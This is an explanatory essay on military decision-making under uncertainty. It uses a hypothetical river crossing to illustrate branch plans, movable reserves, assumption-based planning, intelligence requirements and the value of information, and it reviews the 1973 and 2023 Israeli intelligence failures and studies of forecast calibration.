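### Branch plans, sequels and the commander's intent

NATO distinguishes two kinds of alternative plan. A branch plan covers a "what if?" within the current phase of an operation. At the river, one branch would be to stop the southern crossing and switch to the north if the enemy reserve appears in the south. A sequel covers "what's next?", meaning the following phase. Once across, the force might pursue a retreating enemy, or dig in and wait for supplies if its losses were too heavy.

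Branch plans can also take advantage of favorable events. If the enemy reserve leaves the area, the force could cross at both sites and finish sooner. A branch is only useful if the force can carry it out. A northern branch needs boats that can reach the northern site, artillery within range of the site, and a deadline for choosing the branch. NATO links branches to decision points for this reason.

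No staff can prepare a branch for every possibility. Ten assumptions that can each hold or fail produce 1,024 combinations, but a staff with 12 hours might write three or four plans. For everything else, the commander depends on subordinates who can adapt without waiting for a new order.

To do so, they need to know the purpose of their task. NATO calls for the commander's intent to explain the purpose of the main activities, whether they happen together or in sequence, which risks the commander accepts or refuses, and how all this serves the higher headquarters' objectives. An order to "cross at the southern site at 04:00" doesn't help a company that finds the site blocked. If the order adds that the force must hold the road junction on the far bank by noon to keep enemy reinforcements out of the town, the company can look for another way across.

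This freedom is risky because a company commander knows the local ground better than headquarters does but knows less about what is happening elsewhere. A company that finds an unguarded ford, for example, might cross into an area that its own artillery is about to shell. A clear intent helps subordinates act sensibly despite a gap, but they may still misunderstand the situation.

### A crossing with a movable reserve

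A commander can also avoid committing everything to one guess by holding some troops in reserve at the start, so that part of the decision can wait until more is known. NATO includes a reserve among the elements of an outline plan.

Suppose the commander sends most of the force across in the south but holds some troops, with their own boats, between the two sites. If the enemy reserve is in the north, this plan is worth 80, less than the 100 for a full southern crossing, because fewer troops cross at first. If the enemy reserve is in the south, the leading troops stop, the troops held back cross in the north, and the plan is worth 55.

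| | Enemy reserve in the north (0.6) | Enemy reserve in the south (0.4) | Average value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the north | 20 | 100 | 52 | 20 |
| Commit to the south | 100 | 20 | 68 | 20 |
| Cross in the south with a movable reserve | 80 | 55 | 70 | 55 |

The last plan averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55 = 48 + 22 = 70 points. Compared with a full southern crossing, it scores 20 points lower when the guess is right and 35 higher when it is wrong. Weighted by probability, the loss is 12 points and the gain is 14.

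A two-point advantage means little when the values are rough estimates. The worst-case values differ much more, at 55 against 20, and this difference matters most to a commander whose force could not survive a result of 20.

Better information weakens the case for holding troops back. If *p* is again the probability that the enemy reserve is in the north, the plan with a movable reserve is worth 55 + 25*p* on average, and a full southern crossing is worth 20 + 80*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.64. If a patrol's findings raised *p* to 0.9, the full southern crossing would be worth 92, and the plan with a movable reserve 77.5.

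The plan also adds an assumption that the uncommitted troops can reach the northern site in time. Suppose that if they cannot, a wrong guess leads to the same result of 20 as before. The plan's average then falls by 0.14 points for each percentage point of risk that the move fails. At a risk of about 14 percent, or one in seven, the average is back to 68 and the plan's advantage on that measure is gone. Its worst case is now also 20. The choice of plan could therefore depend on the condition of a road behind the staff's own lines, even though the staff might have spent days studying the enemy reserve.

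### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out a method for finding assumptions of this kind. RAND, an American research organisation, had developed it to help the U.S. Army think up to 30 years ahead. The Army's earlier method extended current trends into a likely future, which worked poorly when the future was very uncertain, as it was after the Cold War. The new method takes an existing plan and examines what the plan depends on. Its five steps also suit a plan that covers only 36 hours:

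1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. The enemy reserve's position and the road between the crossing sites both qualify.
2. Find out which of them could fail within the period the plan covers. The enemy reserve could drive south in two hours, so the assumption that it will stay in the north is vulnerable.
3. Define signposts, events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less safe. Armoured vehicles heading south from the woods would be one.
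4. Choose shaping actions, which try to make an assumption hold or, if its failure would be welcome, make it fail. Noisy preparations at the northern site might keep the enemy reserve there.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption to fail anyway. The movable reserve is a hedge against finding the enemy in the south.

Hedging takes more imagination than shaping because planners must treat a possible failure as though it had already happened. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption is false and planning within it. The staff at the river could imagine that it is 05:00 tomorrow and enemy tanks are firing on the southern boats, then ask what they would wish they had done today. They might decide to put a second set of boats near the northern site, which would also help if the road between the sites were blocked.

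In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most heavily "load-bearing". The assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow is load-bearing but safe, so planners can ignore it. They should concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The hardest of these to find are the ones nobody has written down. One technique is to give outsiders the list of assumptions and tell them that it contains all the planners could think of. People from other backgrounds often notice an obvious omission.

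Dewar also explains how an organisation can lose track of an assumption it once stated openly. When a plan succeeds, its assumptions become part of standard procedure, and eventually everyone accepts them without checking whether they still hold.

The evidence that the method improves plans is thin and comes from its developers. Dewar and his colleagues found that a draft American doctrine of 1987 assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The military revised the text to address this openly, though the lead lasted anyway. In late 2000 they pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth, but the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. These cases show that the method can expose hidden assumptions, but not that the resulting plans did better. Dewar and his colleagues acknowledge that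 nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that even following one plan for many years would prove little without a rival plan for comparison.

### Israel's assumptions in 1973

The surprise attack of October 1973 is a harder test of these rules, although hindsight makes it easier to see which assumption mattered. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, examined the belief, which became known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's airfields and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

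The first part had a sensible basis, because Israeli aircraft had destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967 and Egypt had reason to want protection against a repeat. But President Anwar Sadat chose a limited war that did not require strikes on airfields. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land within range of their anti-aircraft missiles. The commission found that Israeli intelligence had not sufficiently re-examined the conception as circumstances changed and Egypt acquired new weapons.

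Israel's defence plans also depended on receiving a warning, because most of the army consisted of reservists who needed time to mobilise. The head of military intelligence had assured the army that he could warn it in time for an orderly call-up. Planners treated this estimate of his branch's abilities as a fact and based their plans on it, but the commission found no grounds for so absolute a promise.

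Both assumptions would probably have passed NATO's three tests. The conception was logical and had once been realistic, and some assumption about warning was necessary because Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised permanently. The ban on assuming away critical problems would have helped more, because "Egypt will not attack yet" removed the problem that the defence plan existed to solve. Under the rule on branch planning, the staff would also have had to ask how the regular army would cope if the warning came late.

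Planners using assumption-based planning would have marked both beliefs as load-bearing and vulnerable, but signposts alone might not have saved Israel from surprise. An analyst who believed the conception would have watched for Egypt to acquire long-range aircraft and been reassured when none arrived. The build-up of troops along the canal was a more direct signpost, but Egypt disguised it as exercises. Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost should be unambiguous and should not result from an attempt to mislead. Few signposts meet that standard when the enemy knows what its opponent is watching.

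Israel could have hedged by calling up part of its reserve whenever enemy forces near the border passed a certain size, regardless of how its analysts interpreted Egypt's exercises. This would have been expensive, and repeated false alarms would have put pressure on the government to stop. Israel had already raised its readiness that spring for an attack that did not come. Even so, planners could have estimated the cost of partial mobilisation in advance and weighed it against the harm of being caught unprepared.

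### The inquiries into October 2023

Fifty years later, Israel was again surprised by an enemy it believed would not launch a major attack. On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by the Palestinian group Hamas crossed from Gaza and killed more than 1,200 people. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, the army's inquiry found that Israelis believed an 11-day operation in May 2021 had inflicted heavy losses on Hamas and deterred it. In 2022 military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall", and dismissed it as unrealistic.

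Analysts could reasonably have doubted that Hamas would attack in this way, but a plan that seems unlikely can still be the most dangerous course of action. A staff that assessed likelihood and danger separately would have wargamed the plan and prepared a response. A later committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman listed six main causes, including a failure to engage with the plan and a lasting gap between how the army defined threats and how it prepared for them.

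Israel National News reported that, according to the committee, army units had collected high-quality information before the attack, so the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. Izso and Tawfeeq's *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas’ October 7 attack* describes an earlier 19-page army report that found gaps in military intelligence's understanding of Hamas's strategic goals and how it made decisions. Both findings can be true, because the army had the information but its analysts had not used it to work out what Hamas wanted.

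Hamas also encouraged the mistake. It revived protests along the border in the month before the attack. The final 24 hours were completely quiet, and intelligence did not flag the quiet as suspicious. According to Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, the inquiry's central criticism was that the gap between perceived and actual reality kept growing and military intelligence failed to show decision-makers that their approach was wrong. In Dewar's terms, the belief in deterrence had become an assumption that people no longer challenged.

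The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission had reached three of the same findings about 1973: Israel underestimated its enemy, missed warning signs and was unprepared to fight. The center also lists a finding that the army lacked processes for critically reviewing its own estimates. Studying one famous failure evidently did not protect the army from a similar one, which suggests that written rules about assumptions need someone with the authority to enforce them.

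Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* reported that in November 2025 the army's chief of staff appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate how the army had handled the Jericho Wall plan. Numa has since said that it matters more to learn why the failure happened than to establish what happened.

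## How commanders decide what to find out and when to act without it

A staff can investigate the assumptions in its plan. NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the U.S. National Defense University, lists confirming or denying assumptions among the reasons commanders name the information they need most. The staff at the river could send a drone over the northern woods, a patrol to the southern bank or an engineer down the road between the sites. It does not have the time or equipment to check everything, so it must work out which information could change a decision, get that information in time, and act without the rest.

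### Tying questions to decisions

Priority intelligence requirements are part of a longer list called the commander's critical information requirements. The list also includes friendly force information requirements, which concern the commander's own side, such as whether the road can carry trucks loaded with boats. NATO adds a third category, facts about friendly forces that the staff must protect rather than collect, such as the presence of boats near the southern site.

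A decision point is the time or place at which the commander must choose between prepared options. NATO suggests a matrix that lists, for each decision point, the earliest and latest time for the decision and the information it requires. In NATO's example, a commander considers moving to an alternative supply base. The enemy condition is that the threat of a ground attack has degraded the main base for more than two weeks. The friendly conditions are that the new base is ready, that the host country's troops can guard it, and that the commander has the authority to move. Switching to the northern crossing also depends on both the enemy's tanks and the commander's own boats.

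The military history magazine Armchair General gives, as a model, the question of whether the 84th Tank Division will commit one regiment south of the Green River, near a named map reference. The question is listed with the decision it informs (shifting the main effort) and a deadline of 24 hours after the operation starts. The magazine criticizes staffs for often producing a huge list that covers every aspect of the enemy's plan, and gives "where is the reserve" as an example of a poor question. General Frederick Franks, who led an American corps in the 1991 Gulf War, tried to limit himself to six questions.

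By that standard, "Is the reserve in the north or the south?" would be better as "Will the reserve be close enough to the southern site at 04:00 to stop a crossing there?" The second question specifies a place and a time, and the commander would act differently depending on the answer.

### From a question to a sensor

A drone crew cannot photograph an answer to that question, so the staff has to break it down into things people can observe. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01* (2014), a manual on planning the collection of information, describes the sequence. At the river it might look like this:

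| Step | At the river |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the crossing in the south or switch to the north |
| Priority intelligence requirement | Will the reserve be close enough to the southern site at 04:00 to stop a crossing? |
| Indicators | Tanks or fuel trucks near the southern bank, fresh tracks, columns leaving the northern woods |
| Places to watch | The southern bank, the northern woods and the road between them |
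| Specific question | How many armoured vehicles are within five kilometres of the southern site after 22:00? |
| Task | Fly a drone over the southern bank from 22:00 and radio the count at once |

An indicator is a piece of information that points towards or away from an enemy course of action. Something the enemy fails to do can also be an indicator. One indicator rarely proves much, so analysts normally combine several. They usually keep the indicators to themselves, while collectors, such as a drone crew, receive only a specific question. This keeps the crew's job simple, but a crew told to count armoured vehicles may not mention a line of fuel trucks. A paper from DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, warns that intelligence support suffers when analysts and the people who manage collection lose touch.

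Before assigning anyone to collect information, Army intelligence staff check that a requirement is necessary, feasible and complete. Another unit may already have the answer in a database, or a higher headquarters may be able to supply it. The staff then merge similar requirements and rank them by importance to the operation, not by the seniority of whoever asked. A subordinate's question can therefore come first, which seldom happened with the Marines' questions about Kuwait in 1991.

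Next, a collection manager matches questions to sensors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/23* (2023), a doctrine note on surveillance and reconnaissance, has the manager consider what the target looks like, which sensors could observe it, how often they must look, and what weather, threats or laws might prevent them. The manager works down the list in order of priority until the sensors run out. Continuous coverage uses them up quickly because a drone that can stay over its target for 12 hours must fly two missions to cover one day.

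Some questions get no sensor. The manager can still cover a few of them by having a drone photograph minor targets on its way to a major one, or by giving a crew extra tasks to do if it has time. The Ministry of Defence warns against using spare time for any task that needs an assured result. The staff at the river could leave a survey of distant bridges for a crew's spare time, but not the search for the reserve.

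Collection can also reveal the plan. If patrols search only the southern bank, an enemy who spots them may guess where the crossing will be and move the reserve there. The staff could send drones over both sites, but that would leave less flying time for other areas.

### The latest useful time

Information that arrives after a commander has had to make a decision cannot help with that decision. The U.S. Army therefore gives an information requirement a "latest time information is of value", which leaves time to process the information, pass it on and make the decision.

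Suppose it takes three hours to move the boats from the southern site to the northern one. To launch in the north at 04:00, the commander must give the order by 01:00. If the staff needs 45 minutes to interpret the drone's pictures and brief the commander, who then needs 30 minutes to decide, the drone must take the pictures by 23:45.

The reserve needs only two hours to drive from one site to the other, so a picture taken at 23:45, however sharp, leaves it ample time to move before the launch. A second set of boats near the northern site would let the commander's side react faster. The commander could then wait until 03:30 to choose a site and use pictures taken at 02:15. A reserve still parked in the northern woods at 02:15 could not reach the southern site until 04:15, so the staff could answer its question from those pictures.

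How quickly information goes out of date depends on the level of command. According to the briefing *Commander's Intelligence Requirements*, information that is 24 hours old may be good enough for a headquarters running a theatre of war, while information that is 15 minutes old may be too old for a battalion.

Deadlines also change. If the boats arrive late, the staff has longer to look for the reserve. Once the force has launched, where to cross no longer matters, and the drone should move to the road to watch for tanks driving south. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making*, an account of one division's staff work, the collection manager kept reassessing the priority intelligence requirements throughout the operation. The article recommends doing the same for questions about friendly forces, which a staff can easily leave unchanged after writing the order.

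### What an answer is worth

Ranking questions by importance does not tell a commander how much delay or effort an answer deserves. Decision analysts measure this by comparing two averages:

**Value of information = expected result of the best choice after a report − expected result of the best choice without it**

The first average covers every report that might come back, weighted by its probability. If *r* stands for a possible report, *a* for a possible plan and E for an average value, the formula is:

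V = Σ P(*r*) × max E(*a*, given *r*) − max E(*a*)

The sum runs over all the reports, and "max" picks the best plan in each situation.

At the river, with a 0.6 probability that the reserve is in the north, a commander without a report does better to choose the south, which averages 68. A perfect report would let the commander avoid the reserve every time and get 100. Perfect information is therefore worth 100 − 68 = 32, which is the most that any patrol, drone or spy can be worth for this choice.

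Now suppose a drone's report is right 80 percent of the time, whichever site the reserve is at. The chance of a report of "north" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. In 0.48 of that 0.56 the reserve really is in the north, so the report raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86. The same steps for a report of "south" give the second column:

| | Report of "north" | Report of "south" |
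|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting this report | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Probability afterwards that the reserve is in the north | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Average value of crossing in the south | 88.6 | 41.8 |
| Average value of crossing in the north | 31.4 | 78.2 |

The commander crosses in the south after a report of "north" and in the north after a report of "south". The average is 0.56 × 88.6 + 0.44 × 78.2 = 84, so the drone is worth 84 − 68 = 16. It is half as valuable as perfect information, although it is right four times out of five.

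A drone that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because its reports can change the staff's estimate but can't improve the commander's choice. A report of "north" supports the crossing the commander already prefers. A report of "south" lowers the probability that the reserve is in the north to 0.5, which makes both crossings worth 60, so switching gains nothing. Above 60 percent, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.8 to the drone's value.

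The staff can only do this calculation if it knows how often its sensors are right. The UK Ministry of Defence wants to measure how reliable its surveillance systems are and how likely each one is to collect what the commander needs. A drone may be right much more often on a clear test range than over wet woods, where it may miss vehicles under the trees.

### When to stop waiting

If each hour of delay subtracts 4 points, waiting for the better drone is worthwhile only if its report arrives in less than four hours, since 16 ÷ 4 = 4. A perfectly reliable source would be worth waiting for up to eight hours. The commander should not wait for the poor drone at all.

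In practice, the harm from a delay seldom grows evenly with each hour. Three hours of waiting in the dark may do little harm, but a fourth that pushes the crossing into daylight may do enough to outweigh the value of the report. Waiting also takes time from subordinate units, and NATO's planners try to reserve two-thirds of the available time for them.

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait, though commanders sometimes delay because of it. The staff that had tracked the reserve for 30 nights had nothing to gain from another night, and President Obama's decision on the Abbottabad raid followed the same reasoning. The U.S. Marine Corps defines the goal of intelligence as reducing uncertainty to a reasonable level. Under the formula, a commander has reached that level when the drawbacks of getting the next report would outweigh its value.

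### How flexibility replaces information

These figures assume that the commander must commit fully to one site. If the commander can instead hold some troops in a movable reserve between the sites, that plan averages 70 without any report. With the better drone, the commander still does best by committing to the site the report points to, which averages 84. The option of a reserve therefore lowers the drone's value from 16 to 84 − 70 = 14.

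| Accuracy of the report | Value with two committed plans | Value when the movable reserve is also an option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 32 | 30 |
| 80 percent | 16 | 14 |
| 60 percent | 0 | 1.6 |

The Marine Corps Association's *On Intelligence Pt II* makes the same point without numbers. Commanders can reduce risk with operational measures, such as stronger forces, or with intelligence, and in some cases one makes the other unnecessary. A staff short of drones should therefore look for ways to reduce risk through its boats and roads as well as its collection plan.

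In the last row, by contrast, flexibility makes the poor drone slightly more useful. After a report of "south", committing to either crossing is worth 60, but the plan with a movable reserve is worth 67.5. A report too unreliable to justify moving the whole force may still justify holding part of it back.

### An enemy who feeds the sensor

If the staff knows how accurate a report is, the report can't lower the average result, because the commander can ignore it. Deception can make a report harmful because the staff no longer knows how accurate it is. If the commander follows a drone's reports believing they are right 80 percent of the time, but enemy deception has cut that to 40 percent, the average result is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. Without the drone, it would have been 68.

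Dummy tanks can lead a staff to trust a report that contains no information about the real reserve. Suppose the dummies stand in the northern woods whether the reserve is in the north or the south, so that every flight produces a report of "north". The staff, trusting the 80 percent figure, raises the probability that the reserve is in the north from 60 to 86 percent and values a southern crossing at almost 89. The crossing's true average value is still 68 at best, and probably lower, since an enemy has more reason to build dummies in the north when the real tanks are in the south.

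Repeating the flight makes the mistake worse. Two independent reports of "north" from a drone that is 80 percent accurate would justify a probability of 96 percent, but two photographs of the same dummies are not independent. The Ministry of Defence warns about the related errors of using a single source to confirm itself and of circular reporting, in which one report arrives through several channels and looks like several reports.

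The usual defence is to combine different types of sensor. According to a U.S. Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2018), no single means of collection is persistent and accurate enough. At the river, a patrol looking for tracks and an intercept team listening for radio traffic could back up a camera. The enemy can fake tracks and radio traffic too, but only by driving vehicles around and keeping operators on the air, and each extra pretence is another chance to make a mistake.

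Even several sensors can mislead a staff at the same time if the enemy knows what the staff expects. Egypt's repeated exercises in 1973 led Israeli observers to see real troops and draw the wrong conclusion. Hamas stayed quiet on the last day before its October 2023 attack, exploiting the rule that inactivity can be an indicator. In both cases the sensors recorded something true, so better cameras would not have corrected the interpretation. A staff can test for this by asking what it would expect to see if the enemy were trying to mislead it. If that is exactly what it is seeing, the report should barely change its probability estimate.

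### Questions nobody asked

The formula can value only answers that bear on outcomes the staff has listed. The river table has two columns, one for a reserve in the north and one for a reserve in the south. It omits the possibility that the enemy could open a dam upstream and sweep the boats away, so the formula assigns no value to a flight over the dam.

Doctrine has a similar weakness when it ties every question to a planned decision. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), by the U.S. military's Joint Staff J7, observes that senior headquarters that used only such questions had too narrow a view. They focused collection on predictable events, while their efforts to understand the wider situation became improvised and under-resourced. J7 also found that the information behind senior commanders' biggest decisions often came from broad assessments and conversations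 rather than from a specific question.

This conflicts with Armchair General's advice to ask only narrow questions. The advice differs partly because J7 is writing for headquarters that run whole campaigns, while a battalion with one drone can do little open-ended searching. But small units also meet surprises. The staff at the river could assign most of its sensors to the reserve, keep one flight for places nobody has asked about, and tell every patrol to report anything that seems inconsistent with the plan. The Marines revised their plan for Kuwait largely because of evidence they had not been looking for.

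J7 adds that a higher headquarters slows its subordinates down and distracts itself from its own work when it demands reports to support decisions it has already delegated. A company commander who has authority to leave a blocked landing site should not have to answer headquarters' questions about every vehicle on the bank before leaving.

### Choosing without known odds

The calculations above also depend on the probability of 0.6. If that figure is a guess about an unfamiliar enemy commander, the staff may be unable to show that 0.4 would be wrong. At 0.4, the best plan is to cross in the north, which averages 68, compared with 52 for the south. The value of the drone changes too, so the commander cannot use the formula to decide whether to send one until someone supplies the odds.

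A commander can instead ignore probabilities and choose the plan with the best worst case. Here that plan is the movable reserve, provided the troops held back can reach the northern site. The rule is simple but can be far too cautious. A commander following it would choose a plan guaranteed to produce 21 over a southern crossing that produces either 100 or 20.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing plans by their regret, the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same circumstances. A southern crossing has a regret of 0 if the reserve is in the north and 80 if it is in the south. A northern crossing has the reverse. The movable-reserve plan has regrets of 20 and 45. Savage's rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest, so it also selects the movable reserve.

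A commander can also decide what result is good enough and look for the plan that achieves it across the widest range of probabilities. If the commander needs an average of at least 60, the southern crossing is good enough when the probability that the reserve is in the north is 0.5 or more, and the northern crossing when it is 0.5 or less. The movable reserve is good enough at any probability from 0.2 upwards, so it still works if the estimate is much further off. But if the commander needs 75, the movable reserve is good enough only from 0.8 upwards, while the southern crossing is good enough from about 0.69. A flexible plan that is robust for a modest aim can be the wrong choice for an ambitious one, so the commander has to set the required result before comparing plans.

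The staff can often estimate a range for the odds but cannot defend a single figure. If analysts can support a probability of 50 to 70 percent, the southern crossing averages between 60 and 76, and the movable reserve between 67.5 and 72.5. The commander can see what the gamble might gain and lose without pretending the probability is exactly 60 percent.

The staff can also calculate the probabilities at which the best plan changes. On average value, the northern crossing is best below about 43 percent, the movable reserve is best between about 43 and 64 percent, and the southern crossing is best above that. The commander can then ask the intelligence officer whether there is good reason to put the probability above 64 percent, instead of asking for an exact figure. If there isn't, but the officer is sure it is above 43 percent, the commander should hold some troops back as a movable reserve.

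## How well commanders and analysts judge under uncertainty

Under the procedures described so far, a staff compares several plans, assigns probabilities to what it does not know, and judges whether the next report is worth waiting for. People whose jobs involve dangerous decisions often do none of this. Whether that matters depends on how well they judge without the procedures.

### Acting on the first workable plan

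In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began a study for the U.S. Army of how experts decide when they have very little time. They interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience, each about one difficult incident, and identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). At 127 of these points, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it. Commanders compared options side by side in fewer than 12 percent of cases, and most did not feel that they were making decisions.

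Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The commander matches the scene to a pattern learned from experience, which suggests what is causing the trouble, what should happen next and what to do about it. If the match is good, the commander acts. If something looks different, the commander imagines carrying out the action, looks for where it would go wrong, and adjusts it or moves on to another. The commander settles on the first plan that seems workable, which may not be the best one.

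One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign below a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was lying face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, could not think of a simple way to adapt it, and then remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind. His deliberation took less than a minute. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

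At the river, an experienced commander might look at the southern bank, picture the boats landing, notice that the track beyond is too steep for trucks and move the landing 300 metres downstream. The commander could end up with a good southern crossing without ever considering the northern site. NATO's rule that a staff must develop plans that really differ guards against this, but following it takes time. The fire officers also compared options more often when they had more time. At a pumping station, the only incident with decisions that took more than five minutes, they deliberated over options at 8 of 22 decision points. In the other incidents combined, they did so at 10 of 134.

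The interviews relied on memory, and the researchers often had to supply alternatives because the officers could not think of any. To avoid leading the officers, the researchers first asked for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for another explanation only when they found none. The study is good evidence of how experts decide under pressure, but it does not show how often their first idea is right, because the researchers picked incidents that demanded expertise.

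### Five responses to doubt

Staff officers usually have more time than a fire commander. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, asked 102 officers at Israel's Command and General Staff College to describe a decision under uncertainty from their own service. The officers wrote their accounts before their course on decision-making began, so that it would not influence them. Lipshitz and Strauss counted any doubt that blocked or delayed action as uncertainty, and sorted 122 instances into five responses:

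| Response | Share of instances | What it could mean at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the uncertainty | 25% | Send a patrol, ask for advice or follow standard procedure |
| Prepare for the worst | 23% | Put spare boats near the northern site |
| Assume | 22% | Treat the reserve as being in the north until something contradicts it |
| Weigh the options | 19% | List what speaks for and against each site |
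| Suppress the doubt | 11% | Cross in the south and stop discussing the reserve |

Officers responded differently depending on the kind of uncertainty they faced. When they lacked information, they most often made an assumption (12 of 36 instances) and less often tried to reduce the uncertainty (7). They were more likely to try to reduce it when they could not make sense of the situation (20 of 54). When two options looked equally good, they most often weighed pros and cons (15 of 32). The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that officers plan around missing facts and try to resolve confusion.

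People also combine responses. Lipshitz and Strauss cite an earlier study of fighter pilots. When sensors confirmed a threat but could not identify it, the pilots assumed the worst, reasoning that an unidentifiable system was probably new and dangerous. When sensors could not confirm a threat, the pilots assumed there was none, because evading one might expose them to known threats. Even then, some might speed up as a precaution.

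None of the Israeli officers described quantifying a doubt. All of the five responses except suppression have counterparts in doctrine, such as branch plans and reconnaissance. Suppression's true share is probably above 11 percent, because few officers would want to tell an instructor that they had ignored a doubt or taken a gamble. The study did not measure which responses led to good results.

### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

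To find out how good people's judgements are, researchers need many stated probabilities and a record of what happened. They can then check calibration, the match between the probabilities and how often the statements prove true. A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75 percent to a true statement scores 0.0625 on it, and someone who answers "50 percent" to every question scores 0.25.

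Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa made by 15 Canadian government analysts between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, and outside experts established what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent, so the analysts had not simply played safe.

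The analysts' main fault was underconfidence: they were right more often than their probabilities implied. A simple correction, which included changing forecasts of 75 percent to 90 and forecasts of 25 percent to 10, cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and another group used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. Adding the first group back with partial scores raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating every "could" as 50 percent raised it to 0.097, so the exclusions do not explain the analysts' good accuracy. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good accuracy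 and underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

### Officials who were too certain

Officials outside intelligence analysis did far worse in surveys by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), published in the Texas National Security Review, draws on 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four military colleges. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

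Statements to which the officials gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50 percent". The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better by being less certain every time. Members of the public who took one of the surveys did about as badly.

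Officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Overconfidence was even greater on a smaller set of questions about future events.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were shown was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent. A commander who asks only for the chance that the reserve is in the north may therefore get too high a figure, and should ask for the chances of north, south and anywhere else together.

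Errors of this size could change the plan at the river. An officer who is 90 percent sure that the enemy reserve is in the north will prefer a full southern crossing to the plan that keeps a movable reserve. If judgments made with that much confidence are right only 57 percent of the time, the southern crossing averages about 66 and the movable reserve about 69, so the commander should hold some troops back.

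The surveys measured quick intuition, since respondents answered without a staff, documents or much time to think. Friedman argues that the results are still relevant because first impressions influence later analysis and commanders in combat often have nothing else to rely on. Group discussion can correct individual errors, but it can also push people who already agree towards more extreme views.

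### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the Canadian analysts cautious. Analysts must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and they know that a mistake on an important question can have serious consequences. Someone filling in a survey feels little of that pressure. The data fit this explanation, since the analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

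The tasks differed in other ways. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew, often consulted colleagues, and had a manager review each forecast. Friedman's officials answered questions that someone else had chosen, on subjects from oil exports to refugees. Nobody has given both groups the same questions under the same conditions, so the studies cannot separate the effect of accountability from the effects of expertise and review.

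Not all intelligence analysts are underconfident. Friedman describes Nicholas Miller's study of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were very overconfident at first but improved over the years. Another study, of 99 American forecasts on various subjects, found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others.

This makes it risky to correct someone else's estimate by a general rule. Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they think likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and to apply the same discount to other people's advice. Following Friedman's rule would make the Canadian analysts' good forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy their correction before studying the agencies' own records. Most agencies have no such records. In every group Friedman surveyed, participants told him they had never received feedback on the accuracy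 of their estimates, or even known that anyone could collect it.

The two studies also provide very different human benchmarks for software. If the statements a program rated 90 percent likely were true 75 percent of the time, it would be better calibrated than Friedman's officials but worse than the Canadian analysts.

### What two minutes of training did

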